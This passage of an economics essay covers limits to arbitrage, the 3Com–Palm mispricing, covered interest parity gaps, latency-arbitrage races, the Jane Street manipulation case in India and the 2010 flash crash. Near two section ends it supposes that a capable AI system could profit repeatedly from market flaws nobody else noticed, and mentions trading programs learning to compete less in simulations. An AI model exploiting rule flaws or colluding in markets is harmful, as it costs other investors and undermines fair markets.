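| Neither add nor withdraw money | $17.1 million | $77.1 million |
| Withdraw 20 cents per dollar lost | $16.4 million | $76.4 million |
| Withdraw $1 per dollar lost | $12 million | $72 million |
| Withdraw $2 per dollar lost | 0 | $60 million |

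Each withdrawal forces arbitrageurs to sell, which lowers the price and causes further losses and withdrawals. At a price of $76.4 million, the asset is certain to return 31 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the first period, yet the arbitrageurs are selling part of their holding. In the last row they have sold everything, and the price has fallen to what it would be without them.

Arbitrageurs could prepare for this by keeping some cash. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, they do so if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35 per cent, but then they correct less of the error at the start. Funds with their own money could also buy when the others have to sell, and enough of them would undo the effect. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that many outsiders would step in, because few people understand any one specialised market well enough. Arbitrageurs in the model still make money on average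 and push prices towards true value, and Shleifer and Vishny don't claim that arbitrage usually fails. But arbitrageurs have the least influence when the error is largest.

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1990 that noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, create a risk of their own. Two assets may pay the same dividends forever, but an investor who will need to sell next year can't know how much other people's mistakes will affect the prices by then. Careful investors therefore bet too little to bring the two prices together. In their model, noise traders can earn more on average than careful investors because they hold more of the asset that their own mistakes have made risky.

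Shares in the oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell were about as close as real markets come to two claims on the same profits. In 1907 the companies agreed to share their profits 60 to 40, so Royal Dutch as a whole should have been worth one and a half times as much as Shell. For decades its market value was often more than 10 per cent above or below that. Taxes may explain some of the gap, but they hardly explain why it changed direction. Nothing forced the two prices together until the companies merged in 2005.

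Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two winners of the Nobel prize in economics among its partners, bet that the gap between the two shares' prices would close. In 1998 it suffered huge losses on other trades and had to abandon the bet, even though the gap was wider than when the fund had placed it. The partners were right that the gap would close, but that took seven more years, and the fund didn't have enough money to wait.

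### 3Com and Palm

Waiting was a much smaller problem in the case made famous by *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003). 3Com, a computer-network company, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm to the public and announced that it would give the rest to 3Com shareholders before the end of the year. They would receive about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

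Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so the Palm shares that came with each 3Com share were worth about $145. But a 3Com share cost only $81.81. Subtracting one from the other gives the value that the market was placing on everything else 3Com owned:

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −$63.16 a share,

or about −$22 billion in total. The rest of 3Com was a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Since a share can't be worth less than nothing, no model of risk could justify these prices, and the joint hypothesis problem doesn't arise. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* both explained the error to their readers the next day. It lasted for 47 trading days, until 3Com announced that the tax authorities had approved the plan and set a date for it.

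The obvious trade was to buy 100 shares of 3Com and sell short about 150 shares of Palm, but there were few Palm shares to borrow. 3Com still held 95 per cent of them and had legal and tax reasons not to lend. Many of the rest belonged to individuals, whose shares rarely reach the lending market. Brokers and institutions held others, but had generally agreed not to lend them immediately after the sale.

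The supply of borrowed shares grew slowly. At the first count, short sellers had borrowed and sold 19 per cent of the shares that the public had bought. The figure rose to 45 per cent a month later and 148 per cent by July. It can exceed 100 per cent because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The price gap shrank as more borrowed shares reached the market.

*Short Sale Constraints and Overpricing* (Lamont, 2005) explains the effect with a share worth $100. If selling it short costs $1, arbitrageurs can't stop its price from rising to $101. For Palm, Lamont and Thaler could estimate this cost from options. A trader who buys the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and sells someone else the right to buy it at that price, gains when the share falls, much like a short seller. On 17 March Palm traded at $55.25, but traders who did this with options expiring in November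 were in effect selling it at $39.12, or 29 per cent less. Borrowing the shares must therefore have been extremely expensive or impossible.

Option traders, then, knew that Palm was overpriced. At the Palm price implied by options, the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share, which is still low but above zero. Lamont and Thaler conclude that there was usually no money to be made, and call this "market efficiency with very wrong prices". They mention a few brief exceptions in the options market. Lamont traded on these profitably, but he and Thaler suspect that a trade of a few million dollars would have used up the opportunity.

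High borrowing costs explain why nobody corrected Palm's share price, but they don't explain why investors were willing to pay it. At the peak, investors held $2.5 billion of Palm shares that weren't out on loan. Lamont and Thaler think many of these investors didn't know of the cheaper alternatives. Palm wasn't an isolated case, since share prices clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company in six of 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000.

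### An experiment with short selling

Palm is an extreme case, and the effect of obstacles to short selling is hard to measure among ordinary shares, because those that are difficult to short tend to belong to small, obscure companies, which may be mispriced for other reasons. Yongqiang Chu, David Hirshleifer and Liang Ma (2020), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, avoided this problem by using an experiment that American regulators had run. The United States had long restricted short selling while a share's price was falling. In 2005 regulators lifted the restriction for a set of shares that they chose more or less at random, and kept it for the others.

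Chu and colleagues measured well-known anomalies separately in the two groups and found that they became weaker in the group that traders could short more freely. The change came from the shares that the anomalies identify as overpriced, which short sellers would target, while the supposedly underpriced shares behaved much as before. This pattern is hard to explain unless the restriction had been keeping some shares overpriced.

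But the restriction was only a minor obstacle. Lifting it didn't help traders who couldn't find shares to borrow, so the experiment can't show how much a shortage like Palm's matters. Many researchers have also used the experiment to study other outcomes. With so many outcomes tested, some of their findings will be luck, like the best result from many backtests.

### Momentum may be a reward for risk

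Momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, has lasted longer than most other anomalies. One explanation is that traders who bet on it risk rare but heavy losses. Momentum traders short the shares that have fallen furthest. After a crash, many of these are shares in indebted companies that investors expect to fail, and their prices can multiply within months if the economy recovers. This happened in the spring of 2009, and momentum traders lost heavily.

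A hypothetical strategy shows how such a risk can stay hidden. It earns 1 per cent a month for nine years, nearly tripling an investor's money, and then loses 60 per cent in a few months, which cuts the total gain to about 17 per cent. Anyone who studied only the nine good years would see an anomaly and wonder why competition had not removed it.

Compensation for risk explains momentum imperfectly. In standard theory, investors demand a reward for holding assets that lose money when everything else is doing badly, but momentum's worst losses have come while the market was rebounding. Perhaps momentum is a mispricing, and arbitrageurs are afraid to bet enough against the mispricing because a few months of heavy losses could drive away their investors. Average returns would look much the same under either explanation.

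### A gap between currencies that banks leave open

Covered interest parity offers a cleaner test, because the trade carries almost no risk and can last a week or less. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen, and the one-year interest rate is 2 per cent in dollars and zero in yen. An investor with $100 can lend the dollars and end the year with $102, or change them into 10,000 yen, lend the yen, and sign a contract today, called a forward, that fixes the exchange rate for changing the yen back into dollars at the end of the year. Since both routes turn $100 today into a known number of dollars in a year, they should pay the same. That requires a forward rate of about 98.04 yen to the dollar.

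If the forward rate is 97.56 instead, the yen route pays $102.50. A bank that borrows dollars at 2 per cent can take that route and keep 50 cents per $100. Economists measure this gap with the cross-currency basis, which is the direct dollar interest rate minus the dollar rate earned through the foreign currency. Here it is −0.50 percentage points, or −50 basis points.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the cross-currency basis was close to zero for major currencies. In *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (2018), Du, Tepper and Verdelhan examined ten of them and found that the basis averaged 24 basis points in absolute value for three-month contracts and 27 for five-year contracts between 2010 and 2016. The five-year basis for the yen was near −90 basis points at the end of 2015. These deviations occurred in one of the largest markets in the world, with about $3 trillion of daily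 trading in currency forwards and swaps.

Some of the gap could reflect the risk that a borrower would default. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the test with loans backed by collateral, and with bonds that one German state-backed bank had issued in several currencies. After trading costs, the profit still averaged 10 to 20 basis points a year, or $100,000 to $200,000 on a $100 million trade.

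Du and colleagues point out the long wait that ruins arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model can't explain this gap, because it also appears in contracts that last a single night. They attribute it to bank regulation. If a bank has to hold $3 of its shareholders' money for every $100 of assets, however safe, and shareholders expect to earn 10 percentage points more than lenders do, a $100 trade has to earn 30 cents to be worthwhile for the bank. This one earns 10 to 20 cents.

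The timing of the gap supports this explanation. Banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter. The basis on one-month contracts jumps exactly one month before that date, when new contracts start to appear in the report, and the basis on one-week contracts jumps exactly one week before. Three-month contracts appear in a report whenever the bank signs them, and their basis doesn't jump.

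The gap persists in 2026, but it has changed. The three-month yen basis was −53.5 basis points in October 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). The five-year basis has since narrowed to around −29, its least negative level in years, as Bloomberg's *CLO Price Swings Dictated by Tokyo, Wharton-Led Study Shows* reports. The euro basis has turned positive, so the profitable trade, if any, runs in the other direction. Reuters' *Dollar funding stress eases as Middle East conflict de-escalation hopes rise* (2026) put the one-year euro basis at +11.23 in March. Sterling's was also positive, and a strategist quoted in Bloomberg's *Global Risks Renew Dollar Demand in the Currency Swaps Market* (2026) expected the positive euro basis to last. These levels are not strictly comparable with those of 2015, because banks have since replaced the interest rates used to calculate them, and they do not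 account for trading costs.

Two recent studies also find that the gap has lasted. Shin (2026), in *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, tracks the government-bond version of the gap up to June 2025 and finds a persistent component that moves with general financial conditions. Borner and Sorg (2026), in *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve*, study the Swiss franc. They still find distortions around reporting dates, but these have been weaker since 2022, which they think is consistent with recent regulatory changes. If they are right, the size of the gap depends more on banks' reporting requirements than on how hard anyone searches for mispricings.

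### Betting on transformative AI

The longest wait of all may be for a trader who thinks markets have misjudged AI. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, interest rates would be far higher. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

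r = ρ + γg.

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, and γ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. The term ρ measures how much people prefer having things sooner, partly because they might not live to enjoy them later. In Chow and colleagues' baseline, growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. An AI that might kill everyone would also raise the rate, through ρ, because saving is pointless if no one survives to use the money. There is some evidence that individuals respond this way, since people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

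The real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4 per cent. From these low rates, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, they estimated, traders could make at least $1 trillion in American government bonds alone.

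Collecting it would be difficult. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, is worth about $62 at a real rate of 1.6 per cent and about $23 at 5 per cent, so a trader who sells it short makes $39 if the rate soon rises to 5 per cent. If other investors change their minds years before AI transforms the economy, the trader has time to use the profit. If they change their minds only when the transformation happens, the trader will either have died or be living in a world so rich that $39 makes little difference. While the trader waits, a fall in the rate to 0.6 per cent would raise the bond's price by about a third, and the trader would have to put up more money or close the position, as in the German bond example.

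Critics of the argument add that competition can't correct prices here as it usually does. Normally, traders who forecast better than others make money, bet more, and attract imitators. But a forecast about AI in 2050 earns nothing until other investors start to agree with it. Even a profit before 2050 may be weak evidence that the forecast is right. The 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6 per cent in December, so anyone who had bet on higher rates did very well, but rates rose mainly because central banks were fighting inflation.

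Chow and colleagues suggest that people who expect transformative AI soon could instead borrow at low rates now and spend the money, which benefits them even if prices never correct. But few people can borrow much for 30 years at close to the government's rate, and a few who did would barely move it. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors as a group did not expect transformative AI soon, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

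### Whether an error that nobody can use is a loophole

A flaw is exploitable only if someone can gain from it. Most professional traders could gain nothing from Palm's price, but Palm's own shareholders could. Someone who owned 150 Palm shares on the first evening could have sold them at the closing price for $14,259, bought 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181, and kept about $6,000. Without borrowing anything, they would still have received about 150 Palm shares from 3Com later in the year, along with a stake in the rest of 3Com's business. Similarly, a bank near its regulatory limit cannot exploit the currency gap, but a pension fund that already has dollars to lend can use the yen route and earn the extra interest.

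Whether an investor can profit from a known mispricing depends on what they own, what they can borrow and how long they can wait. Better forecasting doesn't provide any of these. But an AI system with plenty of money and no impatient investors could profit from errors that people have known about for years, even if it were no better than they are at finding new ones.

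## Does competition remove flaws in the rules of trading?

Most of the cases so far concerned whether anyone could afford to correct a wrong price. A flaw in the trading rules can produce profits even when every trader knows the right price and has plenty of money. The most common example on modern exchanges is latency arbitrage, which means profiting by acting on public information microseconds before other traders.

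### How the race works

Firms called market makers offer to buy a share slightly below its value and to sell it slightly above. They earn the bid–ask spread when investors accept these offers. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The following example of a race uses invented prices.

1. A market maker in New York offers to sell shares at $100.01 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500.
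2. The price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, so the fund is now worth $100.06. Every firm with a fast data feed sees this at almost the same moment.
3. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, which is now stale.
4. Several other firms send orders to buy at $100.01.
5. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. If that is a purchase, the buyer gains 5 cents a share and the market maker loses 5 cents. Everyone else gets a notice that their message came too late.

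Traders call this sniping. If nine equally fast snipers race against the market maker, it loses nine times in ten.

All the information here is public, so such profits contradict a literal reading of the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis. They don't necessarily contradict Fama's more sensible version, because fast equipment is expensive and the profits may only cover its cost.

### Why more competitors don't shrink the prize

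Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, worked out how wide the spread has to be when sniping is possible. Let h be half the spread. Suppose m investors a minute trade with the market maker, and public news moves the share's value j times a minute. Let L be the average amount a successful sniper gains from one of these moves. A wider spread makes L smaller, because the value has to move further before sniping is profitable.

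With n equally fast firms, one posts the offers and the others snipe. The market maker earns h from each investor but loses the race with probability (n − 1)/n, so its expected profit per minute is

m·h − j·L·(n − 1)/n.

Each sniper wins with probability 1/n and expects j·L/n. Any of these firms can choose either role, so in equilibrium the two must pay the same. Setting them equal gives

m·h = j·L.

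The number of firms, n, cancels out of the condition. Investors pay m·h a minute in spreads, which equals the prize for sniping no matter how many firms compete for it. In this basic model nobody has private information, so the spread would be zero without sniping. Private information would widen the spread, but the condition would still not depend on n.

Suppose five investors a minute trade 100 shares each, and the value moves by 6 cents once a minute. Then 5h = 6 − h, so h is 1 cent and each race is worth 5 cents a share, or $5 for 100 shares. The table compares this with the earlier price-gap example, in which traders competed over how much to buy.

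| Firms | Profit each, per race | Profit of all together, per race | Profit of all together in the price-gap example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.67 | $5 | $187.50 |
| 9 | $0.56 | $5 | $90 |
| 99 | $0.05 | $5 | $9.90 |

In the price-gap example, each extra trader pushed the two prices closer together, but a sniper can't do that. The exchange gives the stale $100.01 offer to the first buyer at that price, so a firm willing to pay $100.03 can't outbid a faster one. It can only buy a faster connection. If firms keep joining until they just break even, they spend the whole $5 on speed.

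Budish and his colleagues tested this on the S&P 500 futures contract in Chicago and the matching fund in New York. The two prices move together almost perfectly over a day but hardly at all over a millisecond, which creates frequent chances to snipe. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 to 7 milliseconds, while the profit per opportunity hardly changed. Slides for a 2015 talk, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, describe the profit as looking like a "constant". Budish and his colleagues estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year.

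McLean and Pontiff found that anomaly returns fell by more than half after publication. By contrast, the firms here had a fourteenth as much time as before, and the faster ones still collected the same amount. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) also says that more competition only raised the speed a firm needed to win.

### Counting races in London

A single pair of assets can't show how much sniping costs investors overall. Ordinary market data record only trades and changes to posted offers, so they omit snipers who arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with help from Britain's financial regulator, which used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those that failed. The data covered the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days in autumn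 2015 and included about 2.2 billion messages.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About 4 per cent of the time, the exchange processed the later message first because its computers introduced tiny random delays. A share's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 per cent of its trading.

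The average race was worth only about £2. In about 20 per cent of races, the winner had lost money a second later, so the profit carries some risk, although it is much more reliable than the profit from most trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of both race wins and race losses. This fits the model well, since equally fast firms should each lose often and a slightly slower firm should almost never win.

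Aquilina and his colleagues estimated that races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The races cost someone trading £10,000 of shares roughly 50p. They also estimated that a trading system without latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of immediate trading by 17 per cent.

### What counts as a race

These estimates depend on which messages count as arriving "at the same time", since a precise enough clock would separate any two. Aquilina and colleagues counted two messages as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon for its sender to have been reacting to the first. The exchange took around 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the quickest firms needed another 29 to respond. If the second message arrived sooner than that, its sender must have been reacting to something else, presumably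 the same news as the first sender. They capped the window at 500 microseconds, because over a longer period the second sender might have seen fresh news from elsewhere.

Using fixed windows of between 50 microseconds and 3 milliseconds instead gives worldwide estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year. By the most inclusive count, 44 per cent of FTSE 100 trading takes place in races, double the main figure. The exact $5 billion figure therefore deserves little weight, especially as it is extrapolated to the whole world from nine weeks on one exchange.

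The method can also count too much or too little. It treats two trading desks at the same firm as rivals, and it may count a race when two traders act within microseconds of each other for unrelated reasons. But it counts a race only if someone loses, so if one firm snipes a stale offer whose owner never tries to cancel it, and nobody else tries to buy, the study leaves out the profit.

Market makers earned an average of about 0.002 per cent of the amount traded on trades outside races, but lost about 0.018 per cent on trades in races. If the races were mostly coincidences, there would be no reason for this difference.

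### Who gains from speed

Investors pay much less to trade than they did when people shouted orders across an exchange floor, as defenders of fast trading point out. Aquilina and colleagues agree that computers have on the whole improved markets. But most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders were competing over microseconds. Investors benefited when computers replaced people, but that doesn't mean they benefit when computers get ten microseconds faster.

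A market maker can also use speed to protect itself. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a study of trading on the Ethereum blockchain, cites a model by Albert Menkveld and Marius Zoican in which a faster exchange lets market makers update stale offers sooner. In the model, the faster exchange widens the spread only if news arrives often compared with ordinary investors. In London, though, the six fastest firms used their speed mostly to take posted offers. In races, they took about 80 per cent of the offers that were hit but had posted only 42 per cent of them. Much of the money won in races therefore came from slower firms that posted prices, and those firms have to recover it from investors through wider spreads.

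Aquilina and colleagues open their paper with two quotations, one calling the market "rigged" and the other calling widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", and find some truth in both. A household saving for retirement can safely ignore 50p, but the total is substantial for a pension fund trading billions and for the handful of firms that collect the money.

### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval would count as simultaneous.

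In the earlier example of the stale offer at $100.01, the market maker now has until the end of the interval to cancel it. If it fails to, the snipers all want to buy shares worth $100.06, and because being first no longer helps, each has to offer more than the others. They bid the price up to about $100.06, which the market maker receives. Competition among the same firms couldn't reduce the profit from sniping under the old rule, but it removes that profit here because they compete on price.

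Speed still matters slightly, because news may break just before an interval ends. If one trader is slower than another by d and the interval lasts L, the chance that both get into the same batch is

(L − d)/L.

*Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order-matching, considers a trader who is one millisecond slower than a rival. If orders are batched every two milliseconds, the slower trader gets into the rival's batch half the time and, if orders in the same batch have equal chances, wins a quarter of the races. Batching every three milliseconds raises this to a third. With an interval of a tenth of a second and a disadvantage of ten microseconds, the slower trader would miss the rival's batch only once in 10,000 races, and nobody would pay much for the speed advantage.

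Longer intervals make investors wait while prices elsewhere keep moving. In some trading systems, longer intervals can even favour snipers. For example, some automated market makers on Ethereum set prices by formula and can't cancel an offer when news breaks. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites work by Milionis and colleagues showing that these market makers lose less when the blockchain processes trades more often. The right fix therefore depends on whether the people posting prices can respond to news.

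### What exchanges have tried

According to *Minimalist Market Design*, the major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions by 2024, though some venues use related systems. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes European exchanges that run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after new European rules capped "dark" trading, in which nobody sees the orders beforehand, and the growth prompted a review by the European regulator. Many investors may just have needed a substitute for dark trading, so the auctions' growth isn't clear evidence of demand for protection against fast traders. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) mentions OneChronos as a newer system built around auctions.

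Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change in March 2020, switching from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading. The Covid crash happened the same month, so a simple comparison of trading costs before and after the switch can't separate its effect from that of the panic.

Other exchanges have tried speed bumps, which are short deliberate delays. The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds but watches prices elsewhere without the delay. When a customer has asked it to keep an order in line with the market price, IEX can therefore update that order before snipers arrive. The delay doesn't change whether a sniper or a market maker arrives first, because it applies equally to both.

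Some proposals would delay only the traders who accept posted offers, giving market makers time to cancel those offers. This protects market makers from snipers, but they could also use the time to cancel offers that an ordinary investor is trying to accept. A delay on one exchange may move the problem to another. In a model by Michael Brolley and David Cimon, informed traders gather on the exchange without the delay. Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators around the world have investigated fast trading and have had to rule on several speed bumps, without reaching a broad consensus.

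### When moving the price is the point

Market manipulation exploits a different flaw in the rules. Many contracts, including options on share indexes, pay out according to prices in another market, so someone who can move those prices can profit from the contracts. The manipulator makes money from price impact, described earlier as a limit on what a trader could earn.

Suppose a trader buys q shares and raises the price by λq, using the same λ as before. At this inflated price, the trader finds other people willing to bet against a fall, in contracts covering D shares. Then the trader sells the q shares and the price drops back. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the trader pays the full inflated price for every share and sells at the original one. The loss on the shares is λq², the gain on the contracts is λqD, and the profit is

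λq(D − q).

The profit is highest when q = D/2, where it equals λD²/4. With λ = 0.001 cents a share and contracts covering 100,000 shares, the trader buys 50,000 shares and raises the price by 50 cents. The shares lose $25,000 and the contracts gain $50,000. Doubling the number of contracts quadruples the maximum profit. The flaw is therefore most profitable where people bet huge amounts on prices that come from a much smaller market.

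Rivals who realised that the price was 50 cents too high could sell and bring it down. But they can't easily distinguish a manipulator from a buyer with good news, and the manipulator only needs the price to stay wrong long enough to take the bets.

### The case against Jane Street

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a large American trading firm, of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI alleged that the firm bought large quantities of the banks' shares and futures to support the index while using index options to make much bigger bets against it. It also alleged that on some days the firm traded heavily towards the close to influence the index value that determined what its options paid. Mint's *Inside Jane Street's fight with Sebi over access to key records* reports that SEBI's order covered 21 dates and called the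 second pattern "Extended Marking the Close".

SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, well over $500 million. It barred the firm from trading in India but lifted the ban after the firm deposited that sum in escrow. The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) reports that, by SEBI's figures, Jane Street made 443.6 billion rupees on index options and lost 76.9 billion on shares and futures across all its Indian trading between January 2023 and March 2025. The model above would produce gains in options and losses in the underlying market, but these totals also include trading that SEBI did not call unlawful, and a firm that honestly hedged one position with another could show a similar pattern.

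Jane Street denies manipulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Soon after the order, the firm described its trades as ordinary index arbitrage. The relative size of the positions helps somewhat to distinguish arbitrage from manipulation, because an arbitrageur's positions roughly cancel, whereas the manipulator in the example holds bets on twice as many shares as it buys. But outsiders would need to know all of a firm's positions to judge.

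In its appeal, the firm relies heavily on two earlier reviews, one by India's National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's own surveillance department that December. According to the appeal, the department examined 53 periods of trading and found no evidence in 48 of them that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options, and only negligible profits in the other five. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports that the reviews covered only 16 months and 17 months of the 27 in SEBI's later order, so they can't fully clear the firm, but they make it harder to treat the allegation as obvious.

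The dispute before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal has so far been about documents. Jane Street wants the reviews, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, and detailed order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI says it has handed over what it relied on, and that the other parties are irrelevant because it isn't alleging collusion. It has also complained about the size of the request, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026). The tribunal reserved its decision on the documents on 21 October 2026 (Tiwari 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). SEBI told the tribunal it was still investigating, so the July 2025 order remains interim.

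Jane Street's lawyer said that SEBI reopened the case after a complaint from a hedge fund based in the United Arab Emirates. If so, a competitor responded to a suspected flaw in the rules by going to the regulator. A firm losing money to a flaw has a reason to report it, but it has the same reason to report a competitor that is merely better at trading.

### Instances and sources

Competition can remove every instance of a flaw without removing its source. In London, firms eliminated each stale offer within microseconds, but new ones kept appearing, and the average large company's shares had 537 races over them a day. The races happened because the exchange processes orders one at a time, in order of arrival, and no trader could change that rule by trading.

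Mispricings also have lasting sources, such as news and other people's mistakes, so new ones keep appearing, but competition reduces the profit from each one. Competition doesn't reduce the profit from speed races, so it continues until someone with authority over the rules acts. Exchanges have little reason to act, because they sell the fast data feeds and the space next to their computers that racing firms need. An exchange that ended the races could attract investors with cheaper trading, but few people would change exchanges to save 50p on £10,000.

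Punishing a manipulator also stops only one instance of manipulation. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two other, related firms over what it alleged was a similar scheme in smaller companies' shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). Penalties may deter others, but the contracts still pay out according to prices that a determined trader can move. Changing how those prices are set addresses the flaw more directly. Revised rules for India's closing auction take effect on 7 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Shares of NSE surge to all-time high, market capitalisation crosses ₹5 trn* (2026). An auction that attracts many traders at the close should make the final price more expensive to move.

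A change to the rules can introduce a new flaw, as the physicists who patched their energy model found, but it can also remove a whole class of flaws. Batch auctions, for example, would leave traders almost nothing to gain from being a microsecond faster.

A very capable AI system would probably gain little from the speed races. A handful of firms already win most of them, each race is worth about £2, and ten microseconds is far too short for a large model to run. The system would gain much more from finding a flaw in the rules that nobody else had noticed. If exploiting the flaw didn't shrink it, the system could profit from it repeatedly, and other traders' skill at correcting prices wouldn't prevent this.

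## Flash crashes and collusion: flaws created by the traders themselves

An exchange can change a rule that rewards sniping, but it has less control over how traders react to one another, and those reactions can also create flaws. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, with no news to explain either movement. In simulations, trading programs have also learned to compete less, which removes much of the pressure that is supposed to correct prices.

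### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate American futures and shares respectively. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) added an analysis of confidential records that identify the account behind every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 and was then worth about $50,000. News about the American stock market as a whole tends to move the E-mini's price first.

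| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owns. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The fastest traders, who had bought some of these contracts, begin selling them again. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, and end up with only about 200 more than they started with. |
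| 2:45:28 | Buyers' standing orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to recover. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price. |

The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4 per cent in the 23 minutes after it.

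The fund company had set its program to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had sold the same number of contracts once before, using some human traders and programs that also took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

A simple model shows why a rule based on volume is dangerous. Let V be the number of contracts that would change hands each minute without the program, and let s be the number that the program sells. If each contract it sells changes hands k times within the minute, total volume is V + ks. Sales settle where s = 0.09(V + ks), which gives

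s = 0.09V/(1 − 0.09k).

| Times each contract changes hands | Program's sales per minute, if V = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | No limit |

When fast traders pass the same contracts around, volume rises even though there may be no new buyers. The program sells more when volume rises, as if the market could absorb it. On the day of the crash, it sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute.

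The fast traders could not have held that many. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, whose combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts. Another 179 accounts belonged to slower market makers, whose combined position never exceeded about half that. All these firms aim to resell quickly, so they are a poor substitute for buyers who want to keep the contracts.

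### How the fall reached individual shares

Some traders bought the cheap futures and sold funds that track the same index, or the shares in it. This ordinary arbitrage carried the selling from Chicago to the share exchanges. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop automatically after a large price movement, in case the data were wrong, so offers to buy disappeared just as more people were trying to sell.

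Many households unintentionally made this worse with stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell a share once its price falls to a set level. When these orders reached an exchange with no real buyers, they were matched with stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices such as a penny. Exchange rules required market makers to post a price, but not a sensible one. Regulators banned stub quotes later that year.

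Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some well-known companies' shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel all the trades that were at least 60 per cent away, but the rest stood, so someone who had sold at 59 per cent below the 2:40 price got nothing back.

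### Explanations for the crash

The official report starts with the order to sell 75,000 contracts. The exchange that runs E-mini trading objected that the order made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and less than 9 per cent while it was being executed. But much of that volume came from fast traders selling the same contracts to one another. This weakens the objection, because an order can be a small share of such trading and still be far larger than anyone wants to hold.

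But others were selling along with the fund company. Kirilenko and colleagues found that investors who sold more contracts than they bought that day often sold more than 5,000 a minute during the fall. Around the bottom they sold between 10,000 and 20,000 a minute, several times the program's average. Investors had been nervous all day, partly about Greek government debt, and there were already fewer buyers than usual when the order arrived.

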